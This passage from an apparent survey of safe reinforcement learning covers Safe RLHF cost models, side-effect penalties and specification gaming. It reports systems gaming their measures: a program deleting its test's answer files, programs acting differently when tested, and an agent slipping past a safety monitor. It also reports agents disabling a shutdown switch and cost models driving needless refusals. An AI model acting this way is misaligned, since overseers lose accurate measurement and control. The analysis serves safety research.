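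When the instructions used unfamiliar synonyms, FLaRe's cost rose from 12.4 to 41.5, while SafeVLA's rose from 1.9 to 2.5. SafeVLA's success rate fell from 86.5% to 74.9%. In tasks that were practically impossible, FLaRe's average cost was 71.7 and SafeVLA's was 2.2, because SafeVLA's robot often explored for a while and then largely stopped moving. Stopping is sensible when the task is impossible, but it would be a fault in a robot that could have succeeded.

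Later papers object that this kind of training only discourages violations. *VLSA* (2025) points out that the trained robot can still take a dangerous action, and it adds a separate safety layer that operates while the robot moves. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a network to estimate whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. The robot learns to pursue reward only in situations where it can, and to recover when it is near the boundary of those situations. The paper reports a 57% lower cost on average and a success rate 13 percentage points higher than SafeVLA's.

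Recent work also changes how costs are produced. *SafeDojo* (2026) predicts future costs with a model that generates video of what the robot's actions would lead to. *ShieldVLA* replaces hand-written cost labels with scores from a vision-language model that follows a rubric. This saves work, but the model's scores can be wrong.

### Learning a cost from human judgements

Designers of language models have relied on learned judgements for longer, because they can't write a test for every harmful sentence. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that safety constraints for these models are complex and depend on context. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Robots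 are harder to train this way. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), physical trials are expensive, and a robot that explores unsafe behaviour can do damage while it learns.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a *cost model* that predicts harm. Crowdworkers first labelled each answer as harmless if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm, and as harmful otherwise. They then ranked pairs of answers separately by harm and by helpfulness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed plan is both the more helpful answer and the more harmful one.

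Separating the two questions made the crowdworkers more consistent. Their agreement rate was 66.5% for harm and 69.0% for helpfulness, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. In *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a follow-up dataset, training on separate rankings also made models more helpful and less harmful than training on a single ranking did.

The cost model learns from the harm ranking and the harmfulness labels together. Suppose the crowdworkers judged answer *a* more harmful than answer *b*. The loss for this pair, which training tries to make small, is

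$$-\log\sigma\big(C(a)-C(b)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_a\,C(a)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_b\,C(b)\big)$$

where *C* is the predicted cost, *s* is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns any number into a probability.

The first term depends only on the difference between the costs, so adding 5 to every cost would leave it unchanged. A ranking alone therefore can't determine where harm begins. The other two terms set that boundary at zero by pushing the costs of harmful answers above it and those of harmless answers below it. If *a* is harmful with a cost of 2 and *b* is harmless with a cost of −1, the loss is about 0.49. If both costs rise by 5, *b* has a cost of 4 despite its harmless label, and the loss rises to about 4.07.

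### What the size of a learned cost means

A learned cost is graded, so an answer with a cost of 6 counts for more than one with a cost of 2. But the size of the cost comes from how predictable people's judgements are. If the costs of two answers differ by 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that a crowdworker will rank the one with the higher cost as more harmful, and this rises to 95% if they differ by 3.

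The gap in cost between two answers can differ from how much worse one is than the other. Suppose 95% of people rank a threat as worse than an insult, and 95% rank instructions for a mass killing as worse than a threat. Both gaps in cost will be about 3, although the second difference in harm is far greater. A designer who wants one killing to outweigh a thousand insults can't get that ratio from rankings alone.

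The rankings still help. Dai and colleagues also trained a language model with a cost based on a safety classifier, which was trained only to predict whether an answer is harmful. Harmlessness improved much less than with the full cost model. The classifier's score also varies with its certainty, so this experiment doesn't compare a graded cost with an indicator. But it does suggest that information about which of two harmful answers is worse helps guide training.

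### A limit on the average answer

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this is hard to enforce with neural networks because the requirement covers every possible answer. Dai and colleagues therefore limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two.

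Costs can be negative, so very harmless answers can offset harmful ones, much as moving away from a hazard offset moving towards it in AutoCost's signed cost. Nine answers with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of 15 average −3. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet even the average limit.

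The right limit also depends on the language model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) set it at −4 for a Llama model, whose average cost was already low, and at 0.8 for a Qwen model, whose average cost was higher. For Llama, the penalty weight rose sharply at a limit of −4.5, and a limit of −5 was impossible to meet. These limits reflect what each model could achieve, as SafeVLA's did. If zero still marks the boundary of harm, a limit of 0.8 allows the average answer to be harmful.

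### Fixed weights and results in 2023

Dai and colleagues compared the Lagrangian method with seven fixed weights on cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged the answers against those of the original model. The two lowest weights improved helpfulness but reduced harmlessness, and the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but did worse than the Lagrangian method's adaptive weight. As in Ubisoft's search, a weight between the tested values might have done better.

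The original model was Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that is long outdated. After three rounds of training, the share of its answers to test questions that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Its Elo ratings, based on human judgements, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which means the final model should beat the original in about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. The constraint doesn't explain all of this improvement, because Dai and colleagues also collected new judgements in each round and, from the second round, added questions designed to provoke harmful answers.

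Helpfulness and harmlessness may also conflict less than this design assumes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), a model trained only to be helpful beat the original model on harmlessness in 60.7% of comparisons. Safe RLHF did so in 76.5%, so using a separate cost still improved harmlessness.

### Harms that the labels miss

A cost model can learn only the harms that its labels record. Code with a security hole, for example, fits none of the 14 categories, and most crowdworkers wouldn't notice the hole and would label the answer harmless. The cost model would then learn to give such code a negative cost. If users find the code helpful, training could make it more common while the measured cost stays within the limit. Each label also covered only a single question and answer, so the labels would miss harm that builds up over a conversation.

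The cost model makes further errors when it predicts the labels. The final version, trained on data from all three rounds, classified 85.8% of answers and ranked 70.4% of pairs correctly. Later work that reuses the model inherits these errors. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, still uses it to train a small language model.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) identifies two specific faults in the cost model. The model reacts to keywords, so it may assign a high cost to an answer that uses an alarming word innocently. It also has to rank one of two harmless answers as worse. The harmfulness labels should keep both answers' costs below zero, but when the limit on average cost is −3, the difference between them still affects training.

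### Optimising an imperfect cost

Training can make a cost model's errors worse, because the language model learns to produce whatever scores well. This is *over-optimisation*, in which the predicted cost keeps falling after the real harm has stopped falling. Suppose 100 possible answers are equally harmful, with a true cost of 0, and the cost model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate will be about −2.5 on average. Choosing that answer appears to improve safety a lot but doesn't reduce the harm.

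Real errors are less random, so a model can learn to exploit them. If refusals usually have low costs, a model might learn to open with a refusal and then give the harmful information. An early Safe RLHF model did something similar when asked for the ideal murder weapon. It said it couldn't answer, described suitable knives and guns, and refused again. Dai and colleagues regard such answers as an intermediate stage in learning to be both helpful and harmless, so over-optimisation is only one possible explanation.

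Safe RLHF used two safeguards against errors in the cost model. A penalty kept the language model's answers close to those it gave before each round, where the cost model was more likely to be accurate. Safe RLHF also trained a new cost model in each round on fresh human judgements of the latest answers. Independent judgements of harm are still necessary, because judges can see differences that the predicted cost doesn't reflect. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Safe RLHF and the paper's own method had almost equal average costs (−2.97 and −3.03) but harmlessness win rates of 76.5% and 82.1%.

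### Needless refusal

False alarms instead encourage the language model to refuse. Suppose 25 of 1,000 answers are harmful and the cost model misjudges 14% of harmful and harmless answers alike. It misses about 4 harmful answers and flags about 137 harmless ones. Training then discourages far more harmless answers than harmful ones, and refusing is an easy way to avoid the cost. Setting the limit on average cost below zero encourages refusals further, because replacing a harmless answer that has a cost of −1 with a refusal that has a cost of −5 helps meet the limit.

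The size of the cost matters even if the model judges risk perfectly. Suppose an assistant earns 1 point for helping with a harmless request, loses *C* points for helping with a harmful one, and gets 0 for refusing. By the same calculation as the indifference point for driving, refusing is better when the probability of harm exceeds 1/(1 + *C*):

| Cost of helping with a harmful request | Refuses if the probability of harm exceeds |
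|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |

A designer worried about weapons might set a cost of 99 for every kind of harm. The assistant would then refuse to tell a joke that had a 2% chance of offending somebody. If the cost were 1 for offence and 99 for help with a weapon, the assistant would tell the joke but still refuse to answer a question if the answer had a 2% chance of helping somebody build a weapon. Graded costs can therefore reduce needless refusals without making the assistant less careful about the worst harms. A penalty for refusing harmless requests is less selective, because it makes the assistant more willing to help with all kinds of requests.

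### Agents that use tools

Needless refusal and severity both matter for language models that act through software tools, for example by deleting files or sending payments. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) classify users' requests and tools' outputs as benign, malicious or sensitive. They train agents in a simulated environment where designers can reward each response separately, and report better resistance to attacks with little loss of usefulness on benign tasks.

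*RUBAS* (2026) replaces a single safe-or-unsafe decision with four scores for the agent's whole course of action: its choice of tools, the inputs it gives them, the safety of its final response, and its helpfulness. An agent that refuses everything would score badly on helpfulness. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) also rewards safe tool use and well-judged refusal. Its training method compares several attempts at the same task, so the agent can score higher by completing the task safely than by refusing it.

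To measure needless refusal, an evaluator has to separate it from incompetence. *AgentBoundary* (2026) reports task success, forbidden side effects and needless refusals separately. It counts a failure as a needless refusal only if the record shows that the agent misjudged its own permissions or the safety of the task.

A measure can cover several kinds of risk without grading how bad each outcome is. AgentBoundary's measure of forbidden side effects records only whether one occurred, so deleting a temporary file counts the same as deleting a customer database. A designer who trains on such a measure could weight each side effect by the damage it does and whether it can be undone. If wrongly deleting the file costs 1 and wrongly deleting the database costs 99, the agent in the refusal example would delete the file even at a 40% risk that it lacked permission, but would not delete the database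 at any risk above 1%.

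## Side-effect penalties: the vase on the conveyor belt

SafeVLA has a separate test for each household hazard, so a robot may still damage something that no test covers. Some researchers have therefore tried to penalise every unnecessary change to the world instead of listing hazards. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind defined a side effect on the podcast AXRP (2021) as an impact on the environment that the agent doesn't need for its objective. Breaking a vase while crossing a room is a side effect, but breaking eggs to make an omelette is not.

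*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) showed that a side-effect penalty can give an agent a reason to break a vase it has just saved, or to take away a person's meal.

### The two parts of the penalty

A side-effect penalty compares the present state of the world with another state, called the *baseline*. The *deviation measure* is a number for how far apart the two states are. At each step the agent receives

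$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

where *r* is the task reward, *s′* is the baseline, *d* is the deviation and β is a weight. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a constraint here because a ban on irreversible changes would also forbid the omelette. With a suitable β, the agent breaks the eggs because the reward for the omelette is large, but walks around the vase because a short detour loses it little.

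The simplest baseline is the *starting state*. Another is *inaction*, the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. Krakovna and colleagues built two small grid worlds in which these baselines fail.

### Saving a vase and then breaking it

In the vase world, a conveyor belt runs across a room of five by five squares. It carries a vase one square to the right after each of the agent's moves, and the vase breaks at the end. The agent earns 50 points for pushing the vase off the belt, and an episode lasts 20 steps. On the map in DeepMind's *ai_safety_gridworlds*, the published code for these worlds, an agent can do the following:

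1. On move 1, it steps down towards the belt, which brings the vase directly below it.
2. On move 2, it steps down again, pushes the vase off the belt and earns 50 points.
3. On moves 3 to 6, it walks around to the other side of the vase.
4. On move 7, it pushes the vase back onto the belt.
5. The vase reaches the end at step 9 and breaks.

In the inaction baseline, where the agent does nothing, the vase breaks at step 4, so from then on an intact vase counts as a deviation. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step that ends with the vase in a different state than in the baseline. An agent that saves the vase and leaves it alone loses 17 points over steps 4 to 20, for a return of 33. An agent that saves the vase and then puts it back on the belt loses only 5 points, over steps 4 to 8, for a return of 45. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour *offsetting*.

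One of their deviation measures, *unreachability*, is 1 − γ<sup>*N*</sup>, where *N* is the smallest number of steps the agent needs to reach the baseline state. After the rescue, the agent needs eight moves to push the vase back, let it break and return to its starting square. With γ = 0.99, staying put gives a deviation of about 0.08 per step. Even a penalty this small favours offsetting, because the agent has already collected its reward and has nothing else to do. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, and the agent still broke the vase with the best one.

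With γ = 1, unreachability penalises only changes that the agent can't undo. The agent can undo the rescue, so it receives no continuing penalty for the intact vase and leaves it alone.

### Taking away a person's meal

In the sushi world, the belt carries a dish to a hungry person, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode, and nothing for moving the dish. It can reach the goal in five moves by two routes. If it goes left and then down, the person eats at step 4. If it goes down first, it pushes the dish off the belt and the person gets nothing.

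Without a penalty, both routes earn 50. With the starting state as the baseline, the missing sushi counts as a deviation even though the agent didn't cause it. At 1 point per step, the agent loses 2 points if it lets the person eat and none if it takes the dish away, so the returns are 48 and 50. Krakovna and colleagues call taking the dish away to avoid the penalty *interference*. In their experiments, agents with this baseline interfered consistently under two of the three deviation measures, while an agent without any penalty usually left the dish alone.

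The unreachability penalty didn't cause interference, because the belt makes the starting state unreachable whatever the agent does, so both routes incur the maximum penalty at every step. The blog post *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* calls this avoiding interference "arguably, for the wrong reason". In an earlier version of the sushi world, which had no goal square, a penalty for irreversible changes did lead the agent to take the dish, according to the Future of Life Institute.

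### Comparing each action with doing nothing

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing for that one step. Krakovna and colleagues later adapted it.

The agent now incurs a penalty for the rescue only once, when it earns the reward. On the next step, the vase stays safe if the agent does nothing, so leaving it there incurs no penalty and putting it back incurs a new one. In the sushi world, the person eats if the agent does nothing, so letting them eat incurs no penalty.

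The table gives the agent's return for the same example. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent loses 1 point for each action that changes whether the vase or dish survives.

| Behaviour | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never touches the vase | −17 | 0 | 0 |
| Saves the vase | 50 | 33 | 49 |
| Saves the vase, then puts it back | 38 | 45 | 48 |
| Lets the person eat | 48 | 50 | 50 |
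| Takes the dish away | 50 | 48 | 49 |

Only the stepwise baseline gives the highest return to the right behaviour in both worlds. In the experiments, it also worked in both worlds with every deviation measure.

The penalty must also cover delayed effects. Just after the agent pushes a vase onto the belt, the vase is still intact, and by the time it breaks, the baseline contains a broken vase too. The program therefore runs two simulations in which the agent does nothing further, one starting from the state after the action and one from the baseline, and compares the outcomes over time. This requires a model of the world, and Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model.

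The stepwise baseline can't penalise harm that inaction would also cause. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road with coffee in the car. If the agent stopped steering, the car would crash and the coffee would spill anyway, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling it. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) add in *SafeLife 1.0* that such an agent might conclude that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive action. A better default would be to follow the road, but Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that such defaults are hard to define for every task.

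The agent also has no reason to correct its own mistakes. Suppose it accidentally knocks a vase onto the belt. It incurs the penalty at once, and from the next step on, the vase will break if the agent does nothing. Letting the vase break therefore adds no further penalty, while saving it may incur a second one.

### Grading by what the agent can no longer do

Whether the penalty is graded depends on the deviation measure. Unreachability takes its maximum value of 1 after any irreversible change, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a third environment, where a box blocks the way to a goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes it to the side. The agent can't restore the exact starting state after either push, so both incur the same penalty and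 the agent takes the shorter route. Indicator costs have the same weakness.

Their alternative, *relative reachability*, is the average loss of reachability over all states:

$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

Here 𝒮 is the set of all states. When γ = 1, *R*(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent can reach state *x* from *s* and 0 if it can't. Two vases, each intact or broken, give four states. An agent can reach all four while both vases are intact, two after it breaks one, and one after it breaks both. The deviation from the intact state is therefore 1/2 for one broken vase and 3/4 for two. In the box world, pushing the box into the corner rules out more states than pushing it to the side, and agents with this measure took the longer route.

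However, the penalty levels off quickly. Each broken vase halves the number of reachable states, so breaking *k* vases gives a deviation of 1 − 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>. Breaking a hundred vases thus incurs less than twice the penalty for breaking one. The measure also gives every state equal weight, regardless of how much people value it, so hurting a person could incur the same penalty as breaking a vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using human feedback to weight the states.

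Relative reachability also takes a lot of computation, because it needs the reachability of every state from every other. MASA's *Conveyor Belt*, a later version of the vase world, has 2,401 numbered states, which form about 5.8 million pairs.

### Attainable utility preservation

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), the method that Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019, replaces the states with a set of extra objectives. The agent doesn't pursue these objectives, but it loses points for changing how well it could pursue them. Its reward is

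$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) is the return the agent could get on objective *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued only that objective. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ is the weight.

Suppose a factory robot could earn 10 on one objective and 6 on another if it did nothing, but only 4 and 5 if it broke a machine. The changes add up to 7, or 44% of the original total of 16. With λ = 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, the penalty for breaking the machine is about 0.29.

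The objectives can be random because breaking a machine lowers the return on many objectives, probably including ones that the designer cares about but forgot to specify. In the box world, five random objectives were enough to keep the box out of the corner.

AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent may gain ability by resisting its designers. In one test, the agent is shut down within two steps unless it disables an off-switch. Disabling the switch increases what the agent can achieve later, so a penalty for losses alone doesn't discourage it. Agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while AUP agents that simulated the consequences of inaction did not.

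A simpler version of AUP, which looked only one step ahead, failed the same test at ordinary weights. An agent that does nothing on the first step can still disable the switch on the second, so waiting appears to lose almost nothing. For an objective that gives 1 point per step for staying on, with a discount factor of 0.996, the penalty before scaling is 1, but it would be 250 if disabling the switch were compared with being shut down.

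Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains as well as losses can discourage useful changes to the world more than penalising losses alone would.

### Results in SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley designed SafeLife, a grid game based on Conway's Game of Life, to test side effects in a less predictable world. Cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for creating patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. Green patterns don't affect its reward, but a careless agent can easily destroy them. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with those that would have been there if the agent had done nothing.

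In Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the random objectives of the earlier tests became impractical, because SafeLife has billions of states. The researchers instead trained a neural network to compress what the agent sees into a single number, and used that number as the only extra objective. They compared AUP with PPO, which had no side-effect penalty:

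| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns | Higher than PPO's | 28% |
| Create patterns among more green cells | Lower than PPO's | 63% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Create patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% |

The size of the improvement varied between experiments. In a second set of runs on the first task, AUP caused just over half the side effects that PPO did and earned 98% of PPO's reward.

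A simpler penalty, which applied to every cell that differed from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP on two of the three tasks without random growth. But the agent earned less reward than with AUP on all four tasks, and usually earned none on the task with random growth. As in the sushi world, the starting-state baseline penalised changes the agent hadn't made.

The researchers raised λ gradually from 0.001 to 0.1, much as Knox and colleagues proposed for collision penalties. A final value of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and higher values made it stop moving.

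They could not explain why one objective worked better than four or eight, when adding objectives had helped in the smaller worlds. They also acknowledge that AUP may miss effects far from the agent if those effects don't change how well it can achieve the extra objectives. This limitation is serious because the penalty measures changes in the agent's abilities, not in other people's welfare. A robot that ruins a neighbour's garden incurs no penalty if none of its extra objectives depend on the garden.

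### Whether designers need a general penalty

In a 2019 talk, Krakovna asked whether agents could learn to avoid side effects from human feedback (slides published by the Future of Life Institute, 2019). Krakovna and colleagues had argued in their paper that it is unclear how well what agents learn this way carries over to new situations, and that a built-in penalty should be more reliable. They also suggested combining the two. Their argument is strongest for harms that people overlook, such as the security holes that Safe RLHF's crowdworkers would probably miss. But no experiment in these small worlds compared the penalty with human feedback.

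The experiments also made tuning easier than it would be in practice. Krakovna and colleagues chose β using a hidden score that recorded whether the agent had broken the vase or taken the sushi. A designer who has such a score could use it as a cost. MASA's version of the vase world does this, with a default cost of 1 when the vase is broken. For unknown side effects, Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a large λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

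*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP by adjusting the weight while the agent operates, with a formal guarantee on the rate of violations. It also replaces the estimated returns on extra objectives with any scoring function the designer chooses. This makes the method more flexible, but the guarantee's usefulness is limited by how well violations are defined.

Other researchers have changed the baseline. *Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks* compares what the agent could still do for later tasks with what it could do under a baseline policy, and proves that this method avoids interference in worlds without randomness. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a weighted rate of harm, measured against a reference action that the designer specifies or takes from a baseline policy. In one of its examples, surgery on early-stage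 patients can cause complications that less invasive treatment would avoid. A reference action suits medicine better than inaction does, because doctors can often name a standard treatment and leaving a patient untreated may be the most harmful choice.

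## Penalties avoided without avoiding the danger

The agent that put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt lowered its penalty by undoing a good effect. Other systems have escaped a penalty, or scored better than their designers intended, without removing the danger or finishing the task. They did so in four main ways:

| Mechanism | Example | Effect of a larger penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted measurement: the danger occurs, but the recorded penalty is too low | Aircraft brakes that exploited a fault in their simulator | None, or it favours the exploit even more |
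| Early termination: failing scores better than carrying on | A game character that dies in order to replay a profitable level | Removes the incentive once it is large enough |
| Delay: the agent puts off the penalty indefinitely | A Tetris player that pauses just before it loses | Makes delay more attractive |
| Uncharged action: part of the unwanted behaviour costs nothing | A bicycle that rides in circles | None, if the penalty doesn't cover that action |

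The aircraft brakes came from an evolutionary search and the Tetris player from a search over button presses, so neither used reinforcement learning. But both methods also select behaviour by its score, so a flaw in the score can cause the same kind of failure.

### Aircraft brakes and a faulty simulator

A cable attached to two drums of tape can stop an incoming aircraft on a runway. A computer sets the brake pressure on the drums. Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, evolved programs for this computer. Each run kept a population of 1,000 programs, tested them in a simulator, and combined and mutated the better ones for 200 generations.

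A program incurred a penalty if the aircraft ran past 335 metres, if the force on the cable exceeded 360 kilonewtons, if the pilot slowed at more than 2.8 g, or if the force on the aircraft's hook exceeded a structural limit. A perfect program would have a total penalty of zero. The penalties were graded. An overrun carried 80% of the maximum penalty, plus an amount that grew with the aircraft's remaining speed, so a program that almost stopped the aircraft scored better than one that hardly braked.

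Feldt's 1998 paper doesn't mention the exploit, but Feldt (2002) explains it in *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms*. Some programs returned "not a number" (NaN), a value that computers use for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. The simulator wrongly treated these landings as successes that had used no energy. The programs got a perfect score, and soon the whole population returned NaN.

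*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives a different cause, although Feldt co-wrote it. In this version, the programs produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

The two accounts may describe parts of the same failure. Feldt's simulator ran in Java, where a floating-point number that grows too large becomes infinity instead of zero. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN ("not a number"), and checking whether NaN is greater than 360 returns false. An enormous force could therefore have produced a NaN that passed every test.

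Under either account, grading the penalty couldn't have helped, because a penalty that rises with force doesn't discourage an enormous force that the simulator records as zero. Doubling the penalty would only have increased the faulty programs' scoring advantage over those that braked properly but made some mistakes.

Programs with near-perfect scores appeared almost at once, which was the first sign of trouble because Feldt had expected the task to take many generations. He traced one simulated landing, found the fault, fixed it, checked the simulator for similar faults and restarted the experiment. In his published results, even the best of 80 programs failed 392 of 10,000 test landings, and the average program failed about 1,299.

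A designer can prevent this error by replacing the rule "penalise if the force is above 360", which gives NaN no penalty, with "penalise unless the force is at most 360", which gives it the full penalty. Trying the penalty function on extreme and undefined values before training would reveal the error.

A penalty that works as written can also produce an unwelcome result. In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, Feldt (1999) found that some evolved programs slowed the pilot less sharply but let the aircraft overrun more, while others did the opposite. Both were legitimate ways to lower a sum of penalties. A designer who dislikes such a trade has to change the weights or set separate limits, because the simulator's measurements are already correct.

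### Programs that behave differently under test

A program can also corrupt a measurement by interfering with the test. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment with GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it. The test scored each program by comparing its output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. One program deleted those files, so the test had nothing to compare against and gave perfect scores to that program and to others that were still broken.

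In another of their cases, Charles Ofria was studying self-copying computer programs and wanted to stop mutations from making them copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he measured the new program's copying rate in an isolated test and deleted the program if it copied itself faster than its parent did. Copying rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test always used the same inputs, and that the surviving programs stopped copying whenever they received those inputs.

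Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same distribution as the normal environment's inputs. This helped, but some programs now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Punishing a visible sign of misbehaviour in a language model can likewise remove the sign without stopping the misbehaviour.

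### Crashing to save time

An accident that ends the episode also ends any penalties the agent would have gone on to collect. Suppose a robot loses 0.1 points per step until it reaches its goal, and 1 point for a crash, which ends the episode. If it crashes at once, its return is −1. If it drives safely for *n* steps without reaching the goal, its return is −0.1*n*. Crashing at once therefore beats any safe but unsuccessful run longer than 10 steps. (If the robot also pays 0.1 for the step in which it crashes, the figure is 11.)

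A reward for reaching the goal may not solve the problem early in training. Let the goal be worth 10 points and the time limit be 200 steps:

| Behaviour | Return |
|---|---|
| Crashes at once | −1 |
| Drives safely for 50 steps and reaches the goal | 5 |
| Drives safely for 200 steps without reaching the goal | −20 |

A robot that reaches the goal with probability *p*, and otherwise drives until the time limit, has an expected return of 5*p* − 20(1 − *p*). This is better than the −1 from crashing at once only if *p* exceeds 0.76. The best policy is to drive to the goal, but an untrained robot rarely gets there, so training favours crashing. A robot that always crashes at once gets no practice at reaching the goal. The crash penalty here is too small for a beginner, whereas with a car that never drives it is too large.

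The designer can raise the crash penalty above the largest total time cost that a crash could avoid, which is 20 points in this example. With a discount factor of 0.99, the time costs can never add up to more than 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, so a crash penalty above 10 is enough for an episode of any length. The designer can also deduct the remaining time costs when the robot crashes. The robot then loses 21 points for a crash at the start, compared with 20 for 200 safe steps.

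A limit on total cost can have the same flaw. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step inside a hazard, and falling over ends the episode but adds no cost. The robot can then stay within its limit by falling over. Falls would need their own cost, preferably with a separate limit.

### Dying to replay a level

In the Atari game Road Runner, an agent can raise its score by dying, even without a time penalty. The player controls a bird chased by a coyote and earns points for eating birdseed and knocking out the coyote. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a known exploit in which the agent dies at a precise moment to repeat part of Level 1, where it earns more points than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. An agent that had learned to play Level 2 well would presumably score more by going on.

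Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent all deaths on Level 1. A person watched a slowed-down version of the game for 4.5 hours and blocked any action that was about to kill the bird. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions and take over from the person. Whenever the Blocker stopped an action, it substituted a safer one and the agent received a penalty.

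The first version worked well early in training, but after 16 million frames the agent was dying almost as often as one without supervision. It had learned to move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. This position looked different from others in the game, which is presumably why the Blocker failed to detect the danger.

Random exploration occasionally led to a death that the Blocker missed. The score rose, and training made that behaviour more common, without the agent needing to know that the Blocker existed. The attempt to prevent early termination thus corrupted the measurement, because the Blocker now classified a fatal action as safe.

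The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker, then retrained it. The death rate fell from 20 to 1 per 10,000 frames, compared with 50 for an unsupervised agent.

### Why a huge penalty did not stop the deaths

Saunders and colleagues also tested a large penalty without blocking. After the period of human supervision, the agent could die on Level 1, but the penalty for dying was 15,000 points larger than the best return that agents had achieved, so dying could never be worthwhile. The agent died far less often than an unsupervised one, but its death rate didn't appear to be falling to zero.

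The researchers looked for the cause of a similar failure in Pong, where they had forbidden the paddle to enter an area near the bottom of the screen. They examined an agent that a Blocker kept out of this area and counted how often it tried to enter:

| Agent's choice of action | Attempts per episode while learning | Attempts per episode with learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Random, according to the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
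| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing randomness while the agent was still learning didn't reduce the attempts, but switching off learning did. This suggests *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new experience. An agent that avoids the forbidden area stops receiving the penalty, so later updates can undo what it learned. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a forbidden action varied between one in a billion and 30%.

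Unlike in the Road Runner exploit, entering the forbidden area didn't improve the agent's score. This failure still limits what a designer can achieve by raising a penalty. The mathematical thresholds for a sufficient penalty concern the optimal policy, and an agent that keeps learning may move away from that policy. Saunders and colleagues therefore kept the Blocker running permanently.

### Pausing before the loss

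*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays Nintendo games. The program analyses a recording of a person playing to find values in the game's memory that tend to rise, such as the score or the level number, then searches for sequences of button presses that make these values rise further. It has no explicit penalty for losing.

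The program played Tetris badly. Placing a piece earns a few points, which the program probably counted as progress, so it stacked pieces quickly without completing a single line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it pressed pause and never resumed.

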